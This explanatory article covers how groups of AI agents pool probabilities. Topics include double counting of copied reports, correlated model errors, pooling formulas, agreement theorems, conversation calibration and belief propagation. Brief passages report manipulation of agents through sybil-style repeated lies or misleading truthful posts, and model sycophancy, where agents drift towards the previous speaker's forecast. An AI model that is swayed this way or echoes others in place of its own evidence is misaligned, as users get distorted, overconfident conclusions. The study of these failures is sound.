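# Aggregating Beliefs Across Interacting AI Agents When Messages May Be Copied or Manipulated

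## Pooling beliefs and the assumption of independent evidence

Belief aggregation means combining several parties' judgements about an unknown fact into a single judgement. Juries do this when they vote, forecasting sites when they pool their users' predictions, and groups of AI agents now do it by exchanging messages. An AI agent is a program, steered by a language model, that can search, read documents, run other software and write to other agents. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who all predict that a firm will default on its debts. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and a third has interviewed its main suppliers. AI agents in the analysts' place would face the same problem. Each has information that the others lack, and the group has to combine it into one answer with one degree of confidence.

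The state is the fact that the agents are trying to establish (default or no default). Evidence is anything an agent has observed whose probability depends on the state. An agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible value of the state, and for a yes-or-no question one number is enough. The prior is the belief before any evidence. The exact posterior is the belief that would result from using all the evidence correctly, and the closer a group of agents gets to it, the better the group does.

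### How evidence adds up

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. This ratio determines how far the evidence should move a belief. Multiplying the odds of yes (the probability of yes over the probability of no) by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, which is a convenient form of Bayes' theorem. Turing (2015) called it the factor principle and illustrated it with an example about a man's death in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking manuscript from the Second World War that became public only decades later.

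In an example from Turing, who admitted that his facts were probably hopeless, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two thirds of the men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8/3. Two fifths of the men who die of heart failure had a father who also died of it, compared with a sixth of the others, which gives a ratio of 12/5. Half had a bedroom on the ground floor, compared with a twentieth of the others, which gives a ratio of 10. For a man who fits all three descriptions, the odds are 1/4 × 8/3 × 12/5 × 10, or 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

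Codebreaking could involve thousands of such factors, so Turing worked with their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The modern version of his scale is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A belief of 0.5 sits at zero, higher beliefs are positive and lower ones negative. Pooling then becomes a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(first likelihood ratio) + ln(second likelihood ratio) + …

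The sum is correct only if, as Turing spelled out, the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both among the men who died of heart failure and among the men who did not. This condition is called conditional independence, and it means that once the state is known, one report gives no further information about another. Reports can still agree often under this condition. For example, two agents who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree 58% of the time because both are tracking the same truth. The condition rules out any further link between them, such as a tendency to be wrong together.

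Turing treated successive letters in a column of cipher as independent and remarked that this was not quite correct but a useful approximation. Whether the same assumption is useful for a group of AI agents depends on how far from independent their reports are, and a small example shows how badly it can fail.

### One report, three messages

Suppose an agent starts from a 50:50 prior and each report is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. A yes report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, about 2.33, whose natural logarithm is 0.847. One yes raises the agent's log odds from 0 to 0.847, a belief of 0.70. If the reports are conditionally independent, a second yes raises the log odds to 1.695, a belief of 0.845, and a third raises them to 2.542, a belief of 0.927. A no report subtracts 0.847, so one yes and one no cancel out.

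Suppose the second and third reports are copies of the first. If the original reads yes, a copy reads yes with probability 1 whether the state is yes or no. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which adds zero to the log odds, so the correct belief stays at 0.70 however many copies arrive. An agent that adds 0.847 for each of the three reports will still end up at 0.927. This error is called double counting, which means treating one piece of evidence as several because it arrives more than once.

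Two matching reports call for a belief of 0.845 if they are independent and 0.700 if one is a copy. The messages look exactly alike in both cases, and Bara proves that no rule that sees only their content can be right both times. Unanimity among independent reports deserves so much weight because three reports of this quality all agree only 37% of the time, whereas three copies always agree.

Language models can make this mistake. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave several models three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely those from one source depended on each other. Where a source's three reports were always identical, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model running without its reasoning mode, weighted them like 2.9 independent reports, although the right weight was 1. Two larger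 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, came within about 0.002 of the right weight in the cases where the reports overlapped only in part. So a strong model can do the arithmetic if it is told how the reports depend on each other, but agents in ordinary use are seldom given that information.

### Where independence breaks down

The simplest failure is a message that returns to its sender. Agent A holds one 70% report and passes its belief to agent B, which has no evidence of its own. B adopts 0.70 and passes that back. If A mistakes this for a second opinion, it moves to 0.845. If the new belief goes round once more, with both agents adding whatever they receive, A reaches 0.986, although there is still only one report. Engineers who pool sensor readings over networks met this problem long before language models existed and, as Bara recounts, call it data incest. The message may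 also return through a loop of many agents, none of which can detect that the evidence has returned to its source.

Reports can share a source even when no message travels in a circle. Bara compares the three analysts in the opening example with three others, whose arguments are detailed and quite different but all derive from the same credit-rating report. Counting the analysts gives three in both cases. Automated research has the same problem. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model reads each retrieved item separately and estimates what it implies about every possible outcome. A fixed formula then combines these estimates with a prior. The formula assumes conditional independence, which the paper notes can be violated when several pages quote one report, so the system tries to group such pages and keep one from each group.

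A shared model is a subtler source of dependence. Agents may read entirely different documents and still misread them in the same way because they had the same training. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten language-model judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones.

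Much of this dependence comes from the system's own design. The program that assigns tasks to the agents, usually called an orchestrator, creates it whenever it sends the same document to five agents or passes one agent's summary to the next. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents may also share retrieval collections and upstream tools. A developer can therefore add agents and see them agree while gaining very little new evidence.

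Independence also fails when someone sends messages to mislead. The likelihood ratio is then wrong because the chance of receiving a given message depends on what the sender wants the group to believe as well as on the state. A manipulator can lie, or send one lie under several names so that it looks corroborated. A manipulator can also mislead with true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful posts to hint at rumours that the posts did not establish, and twelve of fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

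### Scoring a belief

Measuring the harm from double counting requires a way to score probabilities against outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is written as 1 or 0. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses this score as a baseline for AI forecasts. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, so the 50% forecaster scores 0.693. Lower is better on both scores, and both are strictly proper, which means that an agent gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it really holds.

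Shao and colleagues use a convenient breakdown of the Brier score. If the exact posterior is b and the agent states q, the expected score is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

The first term is the uncertainty that no agent could have removed with the available evidence. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than b. In the running example b is 0.70, so the first term is 0.21. The table gives the expected scores of an agent that counts every copy as an independent report.

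| Copies of one 70% report | Belief if each counts as new | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.231 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.262 | 0.838 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.300 | 2.542 |
| Evidence ignored | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Three copies are enough to make the agent do worse than one that ignored the evidence. The two scores diverge further down because the Brier score can never exceed 1, which limits the penalty for extreme overconfidence, while log loss grows without limit as an agent approaches certainty in something false. Differences between pooling methods can therefore look much smaller under the Brier score than under log loss.

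Measuring accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are right, does not reveal the problem. In each of the first four rows, the agent gives the same answer and is right 70% of the time, and only its confidence changes. Real corroboration would have changed accuracy as well as confidence, since the majority of three independent reports is right 78.4% of the time.

Measuring calibration reveals the difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: among all the predictions an agent makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. An agent that states 0.927 and is right 70% of the time is off by 0.227. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Good calibration is not sufficient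 for an agent to be useful. If half the answers in a set are yes, an agent that answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives its users no information about any particular case.

When the state is a quantity, such as a company's revenue, an agent can state an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of such intervals that do contain it. (In research on systems that may decline to answer, coverage means the share of questions they answer.) Bara had a small language model estimate the revenue of fictional companies from short memos, each an imperfect guide to the true figure. With one report per company, coverage was 94.0%. With 32 reports on the same memo, pooled as if they were independent, it fell to 26.3%. The intervals narrowed as though each report came from a separate memo, but the averaged estimate became only slightly more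 accurate. The variance of its error fell from 9177 to 7510, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to about 287.

Agreement is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level multiple-choice question 50 times. On average, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on only 48% of the questions, compared with 52% for the smaller model. These are older models, and in a small rerun GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, but the two were equally accurate.

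Discussion among agents can raise or lower their confidence without making it more accurate. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence after the second round of debate correlated at only 0.10 with correctness, but at 0.69 with the confidence they stated in the first round. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.54 points in runs that ended with a right answer and by 10.49 points in runs that ended with a wrong one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by contrast, debate lowered the mean confidence of panels of model judges by 3.3 to 4.7 points, and deliberation among the judges afterwards restored only part of the loss. In panels that lacked diversity, confidence after deliberation no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

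## What agents must tell each other

After examining evidence, an agent can pass on the answer it favours, the probability it assigns to that answer, or the evidence itself. An agent with one 70% report, as in the running example, could send "yes", "0.70" or the report. The answer is the shortest message but leaves out the most information, since "yes" may stand for a belief of 0.51 or 0.99. A probability preserves the strength of the belief but not the grounds for it. The evidence preserves both, but it can be long, and the recipient has to work out what it implies.

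### Formulas for pooling probabilities

Linear pooling is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities p₁ to pₙ, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Logarithmic pooling applies the weights to the log-odds instead:

log-odds(p) = w₁ log-odds(p₁) + w₂ log-odds(p₂) + … + wₙ log-odds(pₙ)

If the weights add up to 1, both formulas are averages, and neither can produce a belief stronger than the most confident agent's, even when repeated. But agents with separate evidence should often be more confident together than any of them is alone. For example, two agents with independent 70% reports should reach 84.5% together, but both formulas leave them at 70%.

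Setting every weight to 1 turns logarithmic pooling into a plain sum of log-odds, which does give 0.845. But the sum is right only because the prior was 50:50, which has log-odds of zero. With any other prior, each agent's belief already includes it, so a sum over n agents counts it n times. This is double counting again, this time of something that everyone knew at the start. Corrected Bayesian pooling takes out the surplus copies. If p₀ is the belief that the agents share before they look at their private evidence, then

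log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₁) + … + log-odds(pₙ) − (n − 1) log-odds(p₀)

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) derives the formula as follows. Write O for the shared odds and Lᵢ for the likelihood ratio of agent i's private evidence, so that agent i's odds are O × Lᵢ. Multiplying all n agents' odds gives Oⁿ × L₁ × … × Lₙ. The correct odds contain O only once, so we divide the product by O to the power n − 1, which becomes the subtraction in the formula when we take logarithms. The formula is exact if the agents' private evidence is conditionally independent given the state and whatever they all know, every agent reports its exact posterior, and the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

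Chu and Shen tested the formula on a machine that is faulty with probability 0.5. Three agents all see the result of one inspection, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time. The inspection and two of the sensors indicate a fault, and the third sensor indicates no fault. The shared belief that the machine is faulty is then 0.75, and the agents' own beliefs are 0.875, 0.875 and 0.5625. The four ways of combining these beliefs give quite different results.

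| Pooling rule | Pooled belief in a fault |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.771 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0.799 |
| Sum of the log-odds | 0.984 |
| Corrected Bayesian pooling | 0.875 |

The exact posterior is 0.875, because the two disagreeing sensors cancel out and leave the inspection and one sensor.

The full test covered 32 patterns of readings, half of them with an uninformative inspection. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, supplied the probabilities, and a program pooled them. Corrected pooling recovered the exact posterior in all 32 patterns for both models. Its expected log loss was 0.440, compared with 0.514 for the mean and 0.560 for the plain sum. The sum did as well as the corrected formula when the inspection was uninformative (0.482 for both) but far worse when it was informative (0.638 against 0.398). Gemma, a small Google model, got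 8 of its 96 private probabilities wrong, and the loss of its pooled forecasts was 0.043 above the lowest achievable. The formula requires the exact probability that each agent's evidence implies, so good calibration would not have been enough.

### What exact probabilities leave out

Suppose one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are each equally likely to be either of two types, independently of each other. Whichever type an agent sees, the chance that the delivery matches the order is 50%. Both agents correctly report 50%, so no formula that combines only their reports can determine whether the delivery matches. If they told each other the types, they would know for certain.

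Chu and Shen measure this with what they call reporting loss. It is the lowest expected log loss that anyone could achieve from the agents' exact probabilities, minus the lowest that anyone could achieve from all their evidence:

reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Here Y is the state, S is what all the agents know, P is the set of exact probability reports, and U is the private evidence. H is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the items after the bar are known. The reporting loss is zero for the machine and its sensors, and ln 2 (about 0.693) for the connectors, which equals the entire initial uncertainty about Y.

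A harder version of the connector task added capacity and operating temperature, with two levels of each. One agent saw the order and the other saw the product. The experiment used four of the 64 possible pairs for development and the other 60 for testing. Corrected pooling got 44 of the 60 right with each of the three models. Only 18 of the 64 pairs are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would be right on 46 of them, and no method of combining the agents' two probabilities can beat that. The reports did carry some information, since the log loss was 0.479, compared with about 0.59 for stating the base rate every time. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a final model, all three models got all 60 right.

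Reporting loss also predicted how much worse pooled probabilities would score than full evidence as the amount of hidden information varied. In another task, two agents each had a noisy sensor and one bit of a two-bit code, and only the two bits together gave a further clue about the state. Reporting loss ranged from 0 to 0.693 across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the gap between pooled probabilities and full evidence stayed within 0.020 of the predicted value. The smaller model deviated more, partly because it misread the full evidence. In six of the nine settings, its invalid answers made full evidence score worse than pooled probabilities. Reporting loss therefore measures the improvement possible with better messages, which a weak model may not achieve.

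### Agreement without full information

Agents could repeatedly exchange probabilities, revising them each time, until they agree. Economists have studied this process since the 1970s. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

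The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between the two people. Each person's information divides this set into cells. If the first person's posterior is commonly known to be q₁, it must equal q₁ in each of that person's cells. The probability of the event over the whole set is an average over those cells, so it is also q₁. The same argument with the second person's cells gives q₂. Both are the probability of the same event over the same set, so q₁ equals q₂.

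Aumann's example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other gets tails and gives it a 1/3 chance. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. The inference is harder if they could have made any number of tosses, because 2/3 is also the right belief after three heads and a tail. If the first person saw those four tosses and the second saw a single tail, their combined evidence would support 4/7, but their opening reports would still be 2/3 and 1/3, because a probability does not show how much evidence it is based on.

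Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that if each agent's information can take only finitely many forms, agents who keep stating and revising their posteriors always end up agreeing. For any n, they also constructed a case in which two agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree. Each repetition still carries information, because it rules out the possibilities in which the speaker would have changed its mind.

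Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gave the first bound on how long agents could take to agree. Two agents can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, each of which can be as short as two bits. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know. A similar bound holds for a network of agents, and it grows with the number of agents and with the square of the longest distance between any two of them. But Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that it is not practical.

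Aaronson says he cares only whether the agents agree with each other, and agents can agree without pooling their evidence. The two agents in the connector example both start at 50%, and repeating that number to each other changes nothing. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, an online commentary on the 1982 paper, gives an example closer to the problem of copied evidence. A coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, with equal probability, and someone tosses it twice. Each of two agents sees one of the tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. If both see heads, both start at 90% and settle on about 94% after one exchange. If they had also told each other which toss they saw, they would have ended at 90% for the same toss and about 99% for different ones. Ideal reasoners who exchange only probabilities never learn which case they are in, so they can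 do no better than 94%.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that the agreed belief rarely differs from the exact posterior. The gap depends on coincidences in the probabilities, and without them a single exchange almost always reveals everything. For example, if we change the connector example so that 51% of connectors are of the first type, an agent that sees the first type reports 0.51 and an agent that sees the second reports 0.49, so each report reveals the type.

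The reporting loss is zero in this case because the reports contain the information, but that helps little in practice. The recipient has to decode the reported numbers, because the pooling formula cannot extract the information. If both agents see the first type, corrected pooling turns their two reports of 0.51 into about 0.52, although the connectors certainly match. An agent that rounds to the nearest 5% also destroys the signal.

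Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) show in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that agents who are close to agreement are also close to the exact posterior if their information consists of substitutes. Roughly, this means that one agent's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's, and that this remains true however far the conversation has narrowed down what each agent might have seen.

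Two independent 70% reports meet the condition, because the first lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21 and the second lowers it by less, to 0.181. The connectors don't meet it. Learning one connector type alone doesn't lower the score at all, but learning it when you already know the other lowers the score from 0.25 to 0. Designers of a group of agents would therefore want to know whether the agents hold overlapping clues to one fact or different facts that must be combined. If the facts must be combined, agreement among the agents is weak evidence that the group has found the answer.

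### Why answers stall

An agent's answer can hide information that its probability would reveal. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each see one bit, and a certain action is right unless both bits are 0. Alice is sure the action is right if she sees a 1, and still thinks it slightly more likely right than wrong if she sees a 0. She recommends it either way, so Bob learns nothing from the recommendation, but he could have inferred her bit from her probability.

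Their main theoretical result extends this to many rounds, in a task they call chained parities. Alice and Bob hold alternate bits of a string, with each bit equal to +1 or −1. In a version with three bits, Alice has b₁ and b₃, Bob has b₂, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. Alice cannot evaluate the last two terms, which average to zero for her, so she reports 0.70. Bob deduces that b₁ is +1, adds his own bit and reports 0.55. Alice can tell from his report that b₂ is −1, so she evaluates the last term as well and reports 0.45. The exact posterior is therefore 0.45, which favours action 0.

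If they send only their preferred actions, Alice starts with action 1. Bob's belief is 0.55, so he also sends action 1. But if b₂ had been +1, his belief would have been 0.85 and he would have sent the same message, so Alice learns nothing from it. She stays at 0.70 and repeats action 1, and no later message adds information beyond the first bit. In a quarter of cases with these weights, the action they settle on differs from the one the combined evidence favours.

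Shi and colleagues prove the result for strings of any length. When the agents send exact probabilities, each round adds one new bit, and the expected squared error exceeds that of the exact posterior by the sum of the squared weights of the bits not yet shared. In the example, this excess falls from 0.0325 after the first message to 0.01 and then to zero. When the agents send actions, every message repeats the first bit, provided the first weight is larger than the second. Small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, behaved similarly when trained on a 30-bit version. Over five rounds, their error followed the theoretical curve when they sent probabilities but stalled when they sent actions.

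Exact probabilities work in Shi and colleagues' task because every link in the chain shifts the belief a little. They convey nothing in the connector example, which amounts to a chained parity with a weight of 0 on b₁ and 0.5 on b₁b₂. The first bit has no effect by itself there, so Alice's opening report is 0.5 whichever value the bit has, and the chain never starts. Even when the chain does start, each report has to encode the whole history in one number. Two decimal places are too few for this after seven rounds, because there are 128 possible histories and only 101 values to report.

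Exchanging preferred actions works worst when the task needs a lot of communication. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses agents that tell each other their preferred actions until they agree. The value of the action they settle on decays exponentially with the task's communication complexity, the number of bits the best possible conversation would need.

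### Conversation calibration

Real agents do not state exact posteriors. Shi and colleagues model two distortions that are common in language models. One is overconfidence or underconfidence, and the other is sycophancy, which here means that an agent's report drifts towards whatever the previous speaker said. If the exact belief in round k is pₖ, the agent sends

0.5 + c(pₖ − 0.5) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − 0.5)

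where c scales its confidence and λ sets the pull of the previous message. Even a simple distortion can flip a fact. In the three-bit example, suppose b₁ and b₂ are both +1, so that Bob ought to report 0.85. If he is underconfident and halves his distance from 0.5, he sends 0.675. Alice knows that an exact report would be either 0.55 or 0.85. If she takes the nearer value she concludes that b₂ is −1, the opposite of the truth.

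Ordinary calibration is not a strong enough safeguard. Suppose Bob is calibrated when he says 0.7. His action might still be correct only 60% of the time when Alice had just said 0.9 and 80% of the time when she had just said 0.5, because he leans towards her. Conversation calibration rules this out. It requires the first forecast to be calibrated and every later one to match the observed frequencies even after the cases are split by what the previous speaker said:

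Pr(action a is correct | current forecast, previous forecast) = the current forecast's probability for a

A conversation-calibrated forecast already takes proper account of the one before it, so the next agent should start from the later forecast and not add the two together. However, an agent can satisfy conversation calibration by merely repeating a calibrated forecast. The condition therefore makes a message safe to interpret but does not show that any new evidence went into it.

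Shi and colleagues train a small correction model on past conversations with known answers. The model takes the agent's raw forecast and the previous message and outputs a corrected forecast. They prove that, in the chained-parity task and with enough data, this correction undoes any combination of the two distortions and restores the exact posterior.

A further experiment used six-by-six mazes, each with a single correct path. Two agents each saw a different half of the cells and exchanged four messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Small transformers trained for the task solved more mazes with every round of exchanged probabilities, but further rounds of exchanged actions did not help. When the probabilities were deliberately distorted, the agents solved far fewer mazes. If only confidence was distorted, correcting each probability on its own recovered much of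 the loss. If a second distortion was also present, a correction that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of it.

Results for off-the-shelf language models were more mixed. The test used four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini) on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Exchanging the probabilities they stated in words worked slightly better than exchanging actions for GPT-4.1-mini, but no better, and sometimes worse, for the other three. For every model, using corrected probabilities instead of raw ones at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds. The prompt told the models that their moves were timed and that they should hurry, so the raw results may understate what they can do.

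It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from better communication. The start was always in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. This rule did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds. The language-model results are therefore good evidence that raw stated probabilities are unreliable messages, but weaker evidence that corrected ones let agents combine what they know.

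Another way to get a probability is to ask a model the same question ten times and count its answers. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were overconfident.

### Sending the evidence

Probabilities can lose information, but a longer message does not guarantee that the recipient gets the useful facts in a form it can use. When Shi and colleagues also passed on each agent's full written response in the maze experiment, success fell to nearly zero in the two models they tested. GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map. Each agent saw 18 of the 36 cells, so copying out those 18 symbols would have given its partner everything.

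Chu and Shen kept the facts intact by having agents choose which items to send while a program copied the values. Failures then came mainly from which items the agents chose. In the harder connector task, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of 60 right when they sent facts in turn, and every error involved a missing fact. The limit on message length partly caused these errors, because the instructions guided the first speaker to send at most two facts when it had three relevant ones. When each agent could send up to four facts and they did not take turns, both models got all 60 right.

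Sometimes the sender cannot know what matters until it hears from the recipient. In a third task, one agent had a manual listing a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and the other knew which code had come up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). When the agent with the manual spoke first, it could fit in only seven entries, and the pair got 74 of 100 cases right. When the other agent asked first, naming the code, both Qwen models got all 100. Asking first was unnecessary if the sender could compress the whole table to fit the limit. The method failed when agents did not ask, as happened with Gemma in 32 of 50 cases.

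An agent may receive all the information it needs and still fail to use it correctly. The larger Qwen model got 3 of 25 cases wrong when given a complete table of 1,024 entries. It made no errors on the same prompts when its reasoning limit was eight times as high.

When agents discuss a problem in ordinary language, they choose which facts to share, and they often choose badly. Chu and Shen cite results from HiddenBench, a set of tasks in which every agent gets some common information and a private clue. Groups of models reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the clues. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, trace this failure to a habit, first found by psychologists in human groups, of discussing what everyone already knows and neglecting what only one member knows.

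Their system tries to break the habit by steering the conversation. After each message, it averages the agents' beliefs and checks, among other things, whether the group has become confident early without much new evidence. It can then ask the agent that has spoken least for a fact it has not yet shared, or the one that disagrees most to explain why. In tests on 12 models, this was more accurate than fixed speaking orders and free discussion, and sometimes more accurate than giving every agent all the evidence.

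Sending evidence also lets a recipient notice that two messages rest on the same source, which it can never do from a pair of probabilities. It can also take fewer tokens and model calls. In Chu and Shen's sensor task, where sending probabilities loses no information, passing on the three raw readings took 24 tokens and one model call, while passing on probabilities took an average of 33.6 tokens and four calls. For the 1,024-entry table, sending the whole table took about 244 message tokens, compared with 28 for asking first, but asking first used roughly eight times as much computation in total.

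## Why message passing is exact on a tree

The pooling formulas assume that someone collects every agent's report. In many networks nobody does, because each agent exchanges messages with only a few neighbours and relies on them to relay information from the rest. Belief propagation is a rule for what to relay. It gives every agent the exact posterior if the network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two agents, and a few other conditions hold.

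*Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (Pearl, 1982) describes how to update a large network of related hypotheses without a central supervisor. Each variable has its own processor, which communicates only with its neighbours. Without a safeguard, two processors could strengthen each other's beliefs forever, because a stronger belief in a disease makes a symptom more likely, and greater certainty about the symptom makes the disease more credible. Pearl prevents this by ensuring that no processor counts its own contribution again when it comes back from a neighbour.

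### Factor graphs and messages

A factor graph shows how a large probability calculation breaks into small pieces. It has variable nodes, which stand for unknown quantities, and factor nodes, which stand for functions of a few variables each, such as a prior or the likelihood of an observation. A line joins each factor to the variables it involves. The product of all the factors gives the joint probability of any combination of values, up to a constant:

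p(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Finding the probability that one variable has a given value means adding up the joint probability over every combination of values of the others. With 30 yes-or-no variables, that sum has more than 500 million terms.

A tree makes the sum manageable. *FutureMapping 2* (2019), a tutorial on belief propagation for machine perception, starts from any variable x and observes that everything else in the graph connects to x through exactly one of x's factors. Taking x away therefore leaves separate branches that have no variables in common. The big sum becomes a product of smaller sums, one per branch, just as ac + ad + bc + bd becomes (a + b)(c + d). Each smaller sum is a message to x. Applying the same step inside every branch gives the sum-product algorithm, which is another name for belief propagation:

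μ(x→f) = product of μ(g→x) over every factor g joined to x except f

μ(f→x) = sum, over all values of f's other variables y, z, …, of f(x, y, z, …) × μ(y→f) × μ(z→f) × …

b(x) ∝ product of μ(g→x) over every factor g joined to x

The first two lines define the messages, and the third gives the belief. A variable joined to only one factor sends that factor the message 1. When the variables are continuous, integrals replace the sums, as in *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (2026).

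Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, works through a murder with three suspects. From the testimony, the probabilities that each is the killer are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The killer was the last person to hold the weapon with probability 0.8, and each of the other two was with probability 0.1. A laboratory then examines the fingerprints on the weapon and reports likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three suspects. The report is about who held the weapon, so it has to pass through the factor that links the holder to the killer. For the first suspect, the message is

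0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75

and for the other two it is 0.61 and 0.54. Multiplying by the testimony and rescaling raises the probability that the first suspect is the killer from 0.80 to 0.84. The message favours the first suspect less strongly than the laboratory report did, because the last person to hold the weapon may not be the killer.

### The log-odds form

The rules become simpler when all the agents are estimating one yes-or-no state. Give each agent its own copy of the state and a factor for its private evidence. Between each pair of neighbours, put a factor that equals 1 if their copies agree and 0 if they differ. This factor passes messages on unchanged, so only the products remain, and logarithms turn those into sums. If eᵢ is the log of the likelihood ratio of agent i's private evidence, then

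m(i→j) = eᵢ + sum of m(k→i) over all of i's neighbours k except j

log-odds of i's belief = log-odds of the prior + eᵢ + sum of m(k→i) over all of i's neighbours k

Under the exclusion rule, an agent sends each neighbour its own evidence plus every incoming message except that neighbour's. *A Normative Approach to Radicalization in Social Networks* (Bouttier, Leclercq and colleagues, 2023) writes the same rule as the agent's whole belief minus the recipient's last message to it. The prior stays out of the messages, and each agent adds it once to its own belief. This keeps the prior from being counted more than once, as the subtraction does in corrected Bayesian pooling.

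*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) points out that Pearl's update for yes-or-no variables is the same sum of log-odds that Turing used, although Pearl did not present it that way.

### Three agents in a chain

Suppose A is linked to B and B to C. The prior is 50:50, and each agent has an independent report of "yes" that is 70% reliable, which adds 0.847 to the log-odds of yes. All three send messages at the same time.

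In round one, no agent has received anything yet, so each message contains only the sender's own report. B receives 0.847 from both A and C, which brings its total to 2.542. A and C each receive B's report, which brings their totals to 1.695. In round two, B sends A the sum of its own report and C's, 1.695, and sends C the sum of its own report and A's. A and C send B the same messages as before, since neither has another neighbour whose report it could relay.

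| | A's belief | B's belief | C's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| After round one | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.845 |
| After round two | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.927 |

All three now hold the exact posterior for three independent reports, and further rounds change nothing. Each new message has to replace the previous one from the same sender. If A added B's second message to the first, it would count B's report twice and reach 0.967.

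The same reasoning works for a tree of any size. Cutting the link between agents i and j splits the tree into two parts, and the message from i to j contains the evidence of every agent on i's side exactly once. If i has no other neighbours, this is true because i sends only its own evidence. Otherwise, i adds its own evidence to the messages from its other neighbours, each of which covers one branch. These branches can't overlap because a tree has only one path between any two agents. Each agent forms its belief by adding its own evidence to the messages from all its neighbours, so the belief includes everyone's evidence exactly once.

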